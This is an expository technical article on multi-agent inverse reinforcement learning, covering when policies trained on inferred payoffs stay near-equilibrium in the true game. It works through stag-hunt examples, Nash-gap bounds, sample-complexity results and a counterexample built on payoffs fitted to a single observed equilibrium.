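# When policies trained on inferred payoffs fail in the true game: equilibrium uniqueness and entropy-regularised Markov games

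## Background: games whose payoffs are inferred

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what the players of a game want from a record of how they play. Economists worked on this problem first. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) trace this work from 1974, when Daniel McFadden estimated travellers' preferences by assuming that they chose their transport rationally, to later models of competing firms that economists fitted to sales records. Machine-learning researchers took up the single-player version around 2000 and the many-player version some years later.

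Inferring payoffs is useful to people who must act among other decision-makers without knowing their aims. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) gives the examples of a defender facing an attacker, a self-driving car among other drivers, and a wildlife agency planning patrols against poachers. In each case, the others' behaviour can be observed but the payoffs behind it cannot.

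People usually estimate payoffs in order to train policies that they then use in the true game. Bergerault and colleagues stress that estimated payoffs can explain the observed play perfectly and still produce poor strategies when a player optimises for them. A single decision-maker mostly avoids this problem.

### Markov games, policies and equilibria

The stag hunt is a small game that already contains most of the trouble. Two hunters choose at the same moment between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

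| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

A policy assigns a probability to each action available to a player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches alone drops from a payoff of 4 to 3. Hunting hare separately is another, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 1. In a third, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 2/3. Stag then yields 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3 on average, the same as hare, so neither hunter can gain by changing policy.

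A Markov game extends this to a sequence of states. In each state the players act at once, and their joint action sets each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The stag hunt repeated for ever is a Markov game with a single state; a version with more states might let the herd shrink whenever the hunters succeed. A policy $\pi_i$ now gives player $i$'s action probabilities in every state, and the value of a set of policies $\pi$ to player $i$ is the expected sum of payoffs from a starting state $s$, with later payoffs counting for less:

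$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is the player's payoff function, $a_t$ the joint action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A player who earns $r$ at every step receives a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the game, which is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Hunting stag together forever is worth 40 to each hunter at $\gamma = 0.9$. As before, policies are in equilibrium if, from every state, no player can raise their own value by changing only their own policy.

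### From observed play to trained policies

The first of the pipeline's three steps is to collect data. Often this is a record of play, such as the tracks of cars at a junction. *MA-UITD* (2026), for example, infers a separate reward for each of several interacting agents from recorded social behaviour, with no chance to run further trials. In other pipelines, people compare outcomes and mark the one they prefer.

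The second step estimates the payoffs. Researchers usually assume that the observed play is at least approximately an equilibrium, and the feasible payoffs are all the payoff functions that would make it one. Many methods pick one of these functions, but *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recovers a whole set, on the grounds that the data do not justify a single choice.

In the third step, the estimated payoffs and the known or estimated dynamics define the inferred game. A training algorithm finds an equilibrium of that game, and the algorithm's owner uses the resulting policies in the true game, where the actual payoffs apply.

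Payoffs are worth inferring because a copy of the observed behaviour, though simpler to produce, is no help when the situation changes. Waugh and colleagues give the example of drivers who share a road network. An analyst can measure the travel time, distance and number of intersections on every route, but not how much each driver cares about them. An estimate of those weights still applies when a new road is added, unlike a list of past routes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the same case for a single agent, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

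### Why behaviour does not settle the payoffs

Even with one agent and unlimited data, the second step has no unique answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward function that makes an observed policy optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the agent takes action $a_1$ everywhere. As The Gradient states the condition, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

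$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

where $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the list of values the agent gets by carrying on as observed. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the observed action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative would.

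Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. The all-zero reward is one, since it makes every policy optimal. Any positive multiple of such a reward also qualifies, as does the sum of any two. Ng and Russell proposed rules for choosing among them, such as preferring the reward that most clearly separates the observed action from the next best, or the one with the fewest non-zero entries. These preferences are reasonable, but they add no information about what the agent wants.

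Some of this freedom is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Neither does adding $\gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\varphi$ is any function of the state, because the additions cancel in sequence over a whole run and shift every policy's total by the same amount. Other differences matter when the environment changes. A commuter who always takes the motorway may care about speed or may dislike traffic lights, and the two explanations predict different detours if the motorway closes. While it stays open, the wrong explanation does little harm. If the inferred reward makes the observed policy the only optimal one, training in the same environment returns that policy.

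All of a single agent's optimal policies have the same value, so it makes no difference which one training finds. With several players, it can matter. Garrido-Merchán notes that it doesn't in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium gives the same payoffs and players can safely combine policies from different equilibria. Neither property is guaranteed in other games. In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is worth 4 to each hunter and another is worth 3, but a hunter who follows the stag policy while their partner follows the hare policy gets only 1. An inferred game can also have equilibria that the true game lacks, and Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case where training finds one.

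### Three ways to do badly

Trained policies can fail by being exploitable, meaning that some player would do better by abandoning theirs. The standard measure is the Nash gap. For trained policies $\hat\pi$ and true payoffs $R$, Freihaut and Ramponi define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi, R) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i} \left[ V_i(\pi_i, \hat\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\hat\pi) \right]$$

where $\hat\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$. The inner maximum finds the best deviation for one player while the others stay put, and the outer maximum picks the player with the most to gain. The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium of the true game. In the repeated stag hunt, suppose that the row hunter always hunts stag and the column hunter always hunts hare. The row hunter earns 1 per step and could earn 3 by switching, while the column hunter earns 3 and could earn 4. The Nash gap is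 the larger gain, $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) observe in *Matching Multiple Experts* that with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, no Nash gap can exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$, because the gap is a difference between two values that each lie within $1/(1-\gamma)$ of zero. In the results on this subject, doing "arbitrarily badly" means having a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the worst possible up to a constant factor. Such a gap is finite for any one value of $\gamma$ but grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It means that a deviating player gains a fixed amount per step over the whole length of the game, whereas a player who made a single mistake early on would lose a fixed amount only once.

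The Nash gap assumes that the other players keep their strategies fixed. When both hunters hunt hare, the gap is zero, but a hunter who publicly committed to stag would earn 4 instead of 3 if the partner then chose the best response. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi therefore prefer a measure in which one side commits first and the other responds when policies will be deployed among players who adapt.

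Trained policies can also earn less than the observed players did. The value gap is the largest shortfall, over the players, between the value of the observed play and that of the trained policies. If the observed hunters took stags and the trained ones settle on hares, the value gap is $1/(1-\gamma)$ although the Nash gap is zero. Conversely, trained policies can match the observed values and still leave a player with an incentive to deviate. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers an app that recommends routes to drivers and learns from an earlier version of itself. If every driver obeys, matching the old recommendations is enough to leave each driver as well off as before. But a driver who disobeys may bring about a traffic situation that never arose in the data, where the new app can only guess what to recommend. Tang and colleagues prove that an app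 can match the old one exactly when every driver obeys and still leave a driver with an incentive to deviate that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Policies can also fail to coordinate, with each working well with the partner it trained with but not with others. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) isolates this failure in a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. Their shared score is 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. "On means cat" and "on means dog" both work perfectly, but only if both players use the same convention. Alice can instead give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees them a score of 5. In one episode, the language model Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light to mean cat, and GPT-5.2, playing Bob,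 read it as dog. In its reasoning, each model treated its own choice as the natural one.

Ordinary training produces the same effect at scale. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) reports scores from Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, for policies trained only with copies of themselves. On one kitchen layout, they averaged 172 points with their own training partners and 36 with partners from another run of the same algorithm. On another layout, the figures were 154 and −55. Most of this gap closes when recent language models write the policies as program code and are instructed to make them suit unknown partners. The corresponding scores for GPT-6 Astra's policies were 198 and 191 on the first layout, though they still fell from 214 to 177 on its hardest layout.

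Both sets of experiments used games with known payoffs, so a better estimate of the payoffs would not have helped. Computing the Nash gap may not reveal the problem either, depending on which policies it is computed for. The gap is zero for a pair of hunters trained together to hunt stags, and also for a pair trained together to hunt hares. For a pair made up of one hunter from each, it is the $2/(1-\gamma)$ found above.

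### Entropy regularisation

One way to deal with multiple equilibria is to change the game slightly. Entropy regularisation adds to each player's payoff a bonus for randomising, $-\lambda \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ at each step, where the weight $\lambda$ is the temperature. An equilibrium of the modified game is a logit equilibrium. With two players, the first player's policy then satisfies

$$\pi_1(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\, Q_1(s,a,b)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\, Q_1(s,a',b)\right)}$$

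and the second player's has the same form. $Q_1(s,a,b)$ is the first player's payoff for the joint action $(a,b)$ plus the discounted value of what follows, bonuses included. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but no action has probability zero. In a single round of the stag hunt, against a partner who hunts stag half the time, stag is worth 2.5 and hare 3; a hunter at temperature 1 picks hare 62% of the time, and at temperature 0.1 more than 99%.

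The formula also models imperfect players, who make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose them more payoff. Its single-agent form underlies maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular formulation of the inverse problem. Another advantage in games is that only one logit equilibrium remains at a high enough temperature, which removes the problem of equilibrium selection.

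## Proofs of safety when every payoff is nearly right

An inferred game is safe to train on when its payoffs are close to the true ones at every state and joint action, including joint actions that never appear in the data. The uniform payoff error, $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference between the inferred and true payoffs over all states and joint actions. A short proof shows that if $\varepsilon$ is small, every equilibrium of the inferred game has a small Nash gap in the true game.

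### One round of play

Let $u_i$ be player $i$'s expected payoff in the true game and $\hat u_i$ their expected payoff in the inferred game. When players randomise, an expected payoff is a weighted average of entries in the payoff table. The weights are the same in both games, so $u_i$ and $\hat u_i$ still differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be an equilibrium of the inferred game, and suppose that player $i$ switches to some other policy $\pi_i$. Adding and subtracting the inferred payoffs splits the true gain into three terms:

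$$u_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\left[u_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i}) - \hat u_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i})\right]}_{\le\,\varepsilon} + \underbrace{\left[\hat u_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i}) - \hat u_i(\hat\pi)\right]}_{\le\,0} + \underbrace{\left[\hat u_i(\hat\pi) - u_i(\hat\pi)\right]}_{\le\,\varepsilon}$$

The middle term is the player's gain from the same switch in the inferred game. It cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is an equilibrium of that game. Each outer term compares the two games with the policies held fixed, and is at most $\varepsilon$. The Nash gap is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

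*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves this and, in the other direction, that every equilibrium of the true game has a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$ in the inferred one. A list of all policies with an inferred gap of at most $2\varepsilon$ therefore includes every true equilibrium, and no policy on the list has a true gap above $4\varepsilon$.

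We can use the same reasoning to find when an equilibrium remains an exact equilibrium despite the errors. In the stag hunt, a hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt loses 1. Errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in each of the two payoffs can reduce that loss by at most $2\varepsilon$, so hunting stag together is still an equilibrium of the inferred game whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

### Many rounds of play

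In a Markov game, the three-term split works in the same way with values $V_i$ and $\hat V_i$ in place of one-round payoffs, and the middle term is again at most zero. If the dynamics are known, fixed policies lead to the same states and actions with the same probabilities in both games. Only the payoffs differ, by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, so the two values of any fixed policies differ by at most

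$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The two outer terms each contribute at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the Nash gap is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 2 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Estimated dynamics add a second source of error. Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and inferred transition probabilities, meaning the most that they disagree about the chance of landing in any given set of next states. For fixed policies $\pi$, subtracting the equation for $\hat V_i$ from the one for $V_i$ gives

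$$V_i(s)-\hat V_i(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R_i-\hat R_i+\gamma\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\,\hat V_i(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P\,\big(V_i(s')-\hat V_i(s')\big)\Big]$$

where $R_i$, $\hat R_i$, $P$ and $\hat P$ all refer to state $s$ and joint action $a$. The last sum is the original difference one step later, so substituting the equation into itself adds up the other terms over the whole game. The payoff term is at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The dynamics term is at most $\gamma\eta$ times the spread of $\hat V_i$ across states. That spread cannot exceed $D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the distance between the player's highest and lowest inferred payoffs. Adding everything up for both outer terms yields

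$$\text{Nash gap} \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\eta D}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The dynamics error has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a wrong next state can change every later payoff. If training stops at an approximate equilibrium, the bound grows by that equilibrium's gap in the inferred game.

Freihaut and Ramponi use the same split in an appendix, but their printed proof contains errors. They drop the middle term on the grounds that $\hat V_i(\hat\pi) - V_i(\hat\pi)$ cannot be positive, which is false in general; the difference that cannot be positive is $\hat V_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i}) - \hat V_i(\hat\pi)$. Two signs are also wrong. The sum for the trained policies should contain $\hat R_i - R_i$, and the sum for the deviation should contain $P - \hat P$. Their later results take absolute values, so these errors don't affect them.

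### A numerical case

Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, prove the bound with errors in both payoffs and transition probabilities, and apply it to a small example. The example has two players, three states and two actions per player, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The inferred payoffs are off by at most 0.01, and the transition probabilities by at most 0.05 in total variation. Subramanian and colleagues multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so the figures below are divided by $1-\gamma$ to match the Nash gap defined earlier.

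For player 1, the payoff errors contribute $2 \times 0.01/0.1 = 0.2$. The inferred payoffs span $D = 0.9$, so the dynamics errors contribute $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.9/0.01 = 8.1$. The total of 8.3 is nearly useless as a bound, since no gap for this player could exceed $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

Subramanian and colleagues show that we can tighten the bound by replacing the worst case $D/(1-\gamma)$ with the spread of the equilibrium's own inferred values, which we can compute from the solved game. In the example, this spread is only 0.157 for player 1 because all three states have nearly the same value. The dynamics errors then contribute 0.14 instead of 8.1.

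| Nash gap at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the spread of payoffs | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Bound from the spread of equilibrium values | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Actual best gain from deviating | 0.053 | 0.028 |

The actual gains are still 6 to 11 times smaller than the sharper bound. They would reach it only if the errors overstated the payoff of the trained policies and understated that of the best deviation at every step.

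### How many samples it takes

Ward Whitt proved an early version of the result in *Representation and Approximation of Noncooperative Sequential Games* (1980). According to Subramanian and colleagues, the approximate game in Whitt's version can have different states and actions from the original, as when someone solves a large game on a coarser grid.

Later researchers needed the result for simulation-based games, where the payoffs can't be written down but a simulator returns noisy samples of them. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, apply it to a "meta-game" in which each strategy is a whole program, such as one version of AlphaGo. They prove that an equilibrium of the estimated meta-game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one, and work out how many samples this requires. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues combine Yevgeniy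 Vorobeychik's result for the limit of infinitely many samples with finite-sample guarantees in both directions, from the estimated game to the true one and from the true game to the estimated one.

Their simplest guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded samples can stray from its mean. Suppose that payoffs lie in an interval of width $c$, that the payoff table has $K$ entries (one per player and joint action), and that the simulator runs each joint action $m$ times. With probability at least $1-p$, every entry is then accurate to within

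$$\varepsilon = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/p)}{2m}}$$

With two players who have ten strategies each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the analyst needs about 8,500 runs of each joint action to be 99% sure that every payoff error is below 0.05, and so that the Nash gap is below 0.1. With ten such players, the analyst needs only about 24,500 runs of each joint action, but there are ten billion joint actions.

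Several refinements can reduce the number of samples needed. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also derive an error bound that depends on the sampled payoffs instead of the table's size, although at a 10% failure probability it can be tighter only once the table has about 50 million entries. Their other method samples in rounds. When searching for equilibria in which nobody randomises, it stops refining a player's payoff at a joint action once the estimates show that the player would clearly gain by switching. A rough estimate is enough there because that joint action can be neither an equilibrium nor the player's best departure from one. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) continues this line of work, and *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends the guarantee to any property of a game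 that changes at most in proportion to changes in the payoffs.

Work on Markov games usually assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action on request. Learning from logged data is harder. For two-player zero-sum games, Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues found in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) that estimating the dynamics and then solving the estimated game requires a number of samples that is close to optimal in its dependence on the number of states, the length of the game and the accuracy, but not on the number of actions. Freihaut and Ramponi cite a related result by Zhang and colleagues that if the learner cannot use the payoffs while sampling, the number of samples needed grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions.

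Subramanian and colleagues extend the sample-size bounds to games that are not zero-sum. For a Nash gap of $\alpha$, their best result requires a number of samples per state and joint action that grows as $1/((1-\gamma)^3\alpha^2)$, ignoring logarithms. In their three-state example with known payoffs, guaranteeing a gap below 1 with 99% probability requires at least 833,348 samples for each of the 12 combinations of state and joint action with this result, and 11,122,695 with their simpler theorem.

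The proof of both theorems has a weak point. It holds the other players' policies fixed, so that each player faces a single-player problem, and then applies known single-player results. Those results cover problems defined before sampling begins. Here, the other players' policies depend on the same samples, so this step needs a further argument.

The bound derived above avoids the difficulty because it holds for all policies at once. For any one set of next states, the chance that its observed frequency exceeds its true probability by more than $\eta$ is at most $e^{-2n\eta^2}$ after $n$ samples. Three states have six non-empty proper subsets, and there are 12 combinations of state and joint action, so the chance of any such error is at most $72e^{-2n\eta^2}$. A gap below 1 requires $\eta = 1/162$, and about 117,000 samples per combination reduce the chance of error to 1%. That is fewer than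 either theorem requires in this game. But the number of sets doubles with every additional state, so the required sample grows in proportion to the number of states, and the method suits small games.

All of these figures are conservative. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with 833,348 samples per combination, most of the gaps were below 0.001.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) extend the analysis to payoffs inferred from an observed equilibrium in which no player randomises. Their sample size is of order $|S|\prod_i|A_i|/((1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2)$ for payoffs of fixed scale, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ the number of player $i$'s actions. This guarantees only that, for each payoff function in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains one whose equilibria all have small gaps if the first function is the true one. The guarantee gives no way to find that member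 of the estimated set, and other members may be far from the true payoffs at joint actions that the players never chose.

### What a small Nash gap leaves out

The Nash gap doesn't measure any harm that players do to each other. A game with one decision shows this. Player 1 chooses T, for a payoff of 1, or B, for a payoff of $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Player 2 makes no choice, but receives $M$ if player 1 chooses T and nothing if player 1 chooses B.

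| Player 1's choice | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| T | $1$ | $M$ |
| B | $1-\delta$ | $0$ |

The only equilibrium is T. Suppose player 1's inferred payoff is too low for T and too high for B, each by slightly more than $\delta/2$. B then has the higher inferred payoff for player 1 and is the only equilibrium of the inferred game. If player 1 is trained on that game, it loses $\delta$ in the true one, which is just under the permitted $2\varepsilon$, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound cannot be improved. Player 2 loses $M$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, an error of 0.006 in player 1's payoffs is enough for player 1 to lose 0.01 and player 2 to lose its entire payoff of 1.

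Player 2 loses because player 1 is nearly indifferent between two actions that matter a great deal to player 2. The loss doesn't depend on equilibrium selection, since each game has exactly one equilibrium, and player 2's payoff is correct in the inferred game. If the same choice recurs forever, player 2's loss grows to $M/(1-\gamma)$.

Subramanian and colleagues ask whether the trained policies are worth nearly as much, in the true game, as some true equilibrium, but they leave the general question open. If "nearly" means within a bound that depends only on the size of the errors, the range of the payoffs and the length of the game, the T/B game shows that no such bound exists, because $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small while $M$ stays at 1.

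In a two-player zero-sum game, if the trained policies have a Nash gap of $\alpha$, each player's payoff is within $\alpha$ of its equilibrium payoff. Player 1 has an equilibrium policy that secures the value of the game, $V^*$, against any opponent. Switching to that policy would gain player 1 at most $\alpha$, so player 1 must already be getting at least $V^* - \alpha$. The same argument applies to player 2. Neither player can lose much while the other's payoff barely changes, because one player's loss is the other's gain.

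### When the errors shrink to zero

Suppose an analyst keeps collecting data, so that the uniform error and any error in the dynamics approach zero, and retrains the policies to an equilibrium of each new inferred game. The set of all policies is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of the trained policies converges to a limit. Their Nash gaps in the true game shrink to zero, and the gap varies continuously with the policies, so the gap at any such limit is zero and the limit is an equilibrium of the true game.

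If the true game has only one equilibrium, the trained policies must approach it. Otherwise, infinitely many of them would stay some fixed distance away, and a subsequence of these would converge to a second equilibrium. Uniqueness in the true game therefore ensures that every player's payoff approaches its equilibrium level, including player 2's in the T/B game.

The argument gives no rate of convergence. In the T/B game, training gives the wrong answer until the error falls below $\delta/2$ and exactly the right answer after that, but the analyst does not know $\delta$. However small the error, there is a game with a unique equilibrium in which it makes player 2 lose the full $M$. Entropy regularisation can provide a rate.

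A true equilibrium need not be the limit of equilibria of inferred games, so the converse of the limit result fails. If $\delta = 0$, both T and B are equilibria, but an inferred game that overrates B by any amount has only B. True equilibria do remain approximate equilibria of the inferred game, where T has a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied this direction in *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (1986), which examines when the equilibria of a game arise as limits of approximate equilibria of simpler games.

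Cases like $\delta = 0$ are exceptional. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem by Ulrich Doraszelski and Juan Escobar that almost all Markov games have finitely many equilibria, and that nearby games have equilibria close to each of them. The theorem does not specify how near a game has to be. For the exceptional cases, game theorists assign an integer called the index to each connected group of equilibria. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (2023) reviews the main facts. A group with a nonzero index survives every sufficiently small payoff change, meaning that some equilibrium remains near the group. A group with index zero can vanish under an arbitrarily small change to a strategically equivalent version of the game. At $\delta = 0$, T, B and all mixtures of them form a single group that survives, but player 2's payoff ranges from 0 to $M$ within it.

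*Infinite Player Noncooperative Games and the Continuity of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence* extends the limit result to a class of games with infinitely many players. Exact equilibria are more fragile when players have a continuum of actions. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) shows that an arbitrarily small change to one player's payoff function can destroy any equilibrium in such games. A small change in payoffs can still have a steep slope, and a player at an equilibrium inside the range of actions will move if the slope of their payoff there is no longer zero. The old equilibrium's gap is still at most $2\varepsilon$, however, because the three-term argument uses the payoffs and not their slopes.

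The true game may have several equilibria even if the inferred game has only one and their payoffs are nearly the same. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (Viossat, 2009) examines whether small payoff changes preserve uniqueness. M. J. M. Jansen proved in 1981 that if a two-player, one-round game has a unique Nash equilibrium, so does every game with close enough payoffs. With three players, an arbitrarily small change can create additional equilibria. Uniqueness among the symmetric equilibria of a symmetric two-player game can also be lost this way, unless the equilibrium is quasi-strict, meaning that each player gives positive probability to every best response. Viossat shows that uniqueness is robust for any number of players if the game also has only one correlated equilibrium, in which players may condition their actions on a mediator's signals. None of these results specifies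 how close the inferred payoffs must be to the true ones.

Extra equilibria in the inferred game do little harm if the true game has only one. The $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ bound assumes that all players take their policies from the same inferred equilibrium, and Subramanian and colleagues set aside the case where each player computes a different one. That case is a serious problem in the stag hunt even with perfect payoffs, since one hunter may go for the stag and the other for a hare. But when the true game has a single equilibrium and the errors are small enough, every inferred equilibrium lies close to it. The players can then train separately, because policies from different inferred equilibria are nearly compatible.

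## Counterexample: payoffs fitted to one observed equilibrium

The bound $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is weak when payoffs are inferred from one observed equilibrium, because the inferred payoffs can be badly wrong at joint actions nobody has played. Freihaut and Ramponi give a counterexample (Proposition 3.4, proved as Theorem D.1) in which policies trained on such payoffs can have a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, even though the analyst knows the dynamics and the observed policies exactly.

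### The true game

The game has two players and four states (the proof lists a fifth but never uses it). Play starts in $s_0$, where each player chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$. The game moves to $s_1$ if both choose $a_1$, to $s_3$ if both choose $a_2$, and to $s_2$ if their choices differ. It then stays there for ever, whatever the players do. Each player receives 1 per step in $s_1$ and $s_3$, and nothing in $s_2$. The payoffs in $s_0$ are as follows, with player 1 choosing the row and player 1's payoff first:

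| True payoffs in $s_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A payoff of 1 per step from the next step onwards is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Adding it where it applies gives the total value of each joint action:

| True values at $\gamma = 0.9$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 12, 11 | 0, 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 0 | 11, 12 |

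Both players want to match, but player 1 prefers to match on $a_1$ and player 2 on $a_2$. Each matching pair is an equilibrium, and there is another in which both players randomise. The mismatched pairs are not equilibria, because either player could gain at least 11 by switching.

### The inferred payoffs

Suppose that the observed players both choose $a_1$. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example of payoffs that an inference algorithm might then return. In $s_0$ they are:

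| Inferred payoffs in $s_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| $a_2$ | 2, −1 | −2, −2 |

In the later states, each player's inferred payoff is 1 per step in $s_1$ and $s_2$, and −1 per step in $s_3$. The totals are:

| Inferred values at $\gamma = 0.9$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 11, 11 | 8, 11 |
| $a_2$ | 11, 8 | −11, −11 |

At $(a_1,a_1)$, a player who switches alone still gets 11. The observed play is therefore an equilibrium of the inferred game, and the payoffs are feasible. At $(a_1,a_2)$, switching alone would lower player 1's payoff from 8 to −11 and leave player 2's at 11, so this is also an equilibrium. By symmetry, $(a_2,a_1)$ is an equilibrium too. However, $(a_2,a_2)$ is not, because either player could raise their payoff from −11 to 8 by switching alone.

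A training algorithm guaranteed only to find an equilibrium may return any of these three pairs. In the true game, both players get nothing when their actions differ. Either player could get $2+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ by switching from $(a_1,a_2)$, or $3+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ by switching from $(a_2,a_1)$.

| Trained policies | Gap in the inferred game | True Nash gap, $\gamma = 0.9$ | True Nash gap, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
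|---|---|---|---|
| $(a_1,a_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(a_1,a_2)$ | 0 | 11 | 101 |
| $(a_2,a_1)$ | 0 | 12 | 102 |

If training returns each pair equally often, the average gap is $1 + \frac{2}{3(1-\gamma)}$, or about 7.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 67.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The counterexample is consistent with the safety proof. Player 2's inferred payoff at $(a_2,a_2)$ is −2 instead of 3, so the uniform payoff error is 5, and for that error the bound allows a gap of 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

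### What the observed play leaves open

An equilibrium condition compares one player's actions while the other players keep to their observed ones. Here, it compares player 1's values at $(a_1,a_1)$ and $(a_2,a_1)$. It doesn't involve player 1's payoffs at $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(a_2,a_2)$, which arise only if player 2 chooses $a_2$, so an algorithm can assign them any values.

The same holds for any observed equilibrium in which no player randomises. Let $a^*(s)$ be the observed joint action in state $s$. Player $i$'s payoffs are feasible exactly when there are a function $V_i$ of the state and numbers $A_i(s,a_i) \ge 0$, with $A_i(s,a_i^*) = 0$, such that

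$$R_i(s,a_i,a^*_{-i}) = V_i(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a^*_{-i})\,V_i(s') - A_i(s,a_i)$$

$V_i$ is the value of the observed play, and $A_i$ is what the player loses by deviating from it once. The formula restricts $R_i$ only at joint actions where the other players act as observed, and leaves it free at all others. With two players and two actions each, half of a player's payoffs are free in every state. With ten players and ten actions each, a player has ten billion payoffs per state, and the formula restricts ten of them.

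Lemma C.4, Freihaut and Ramponi's version of this formula, is too narrow. It covers every joint action and sets the loss to zero wherever another player departs from the observed play. Player 1 would then have to be as well off at $(a_1,a_2)$ as at $(a_1,a_1)$, which excludes the true payoffs of their own counterexample.

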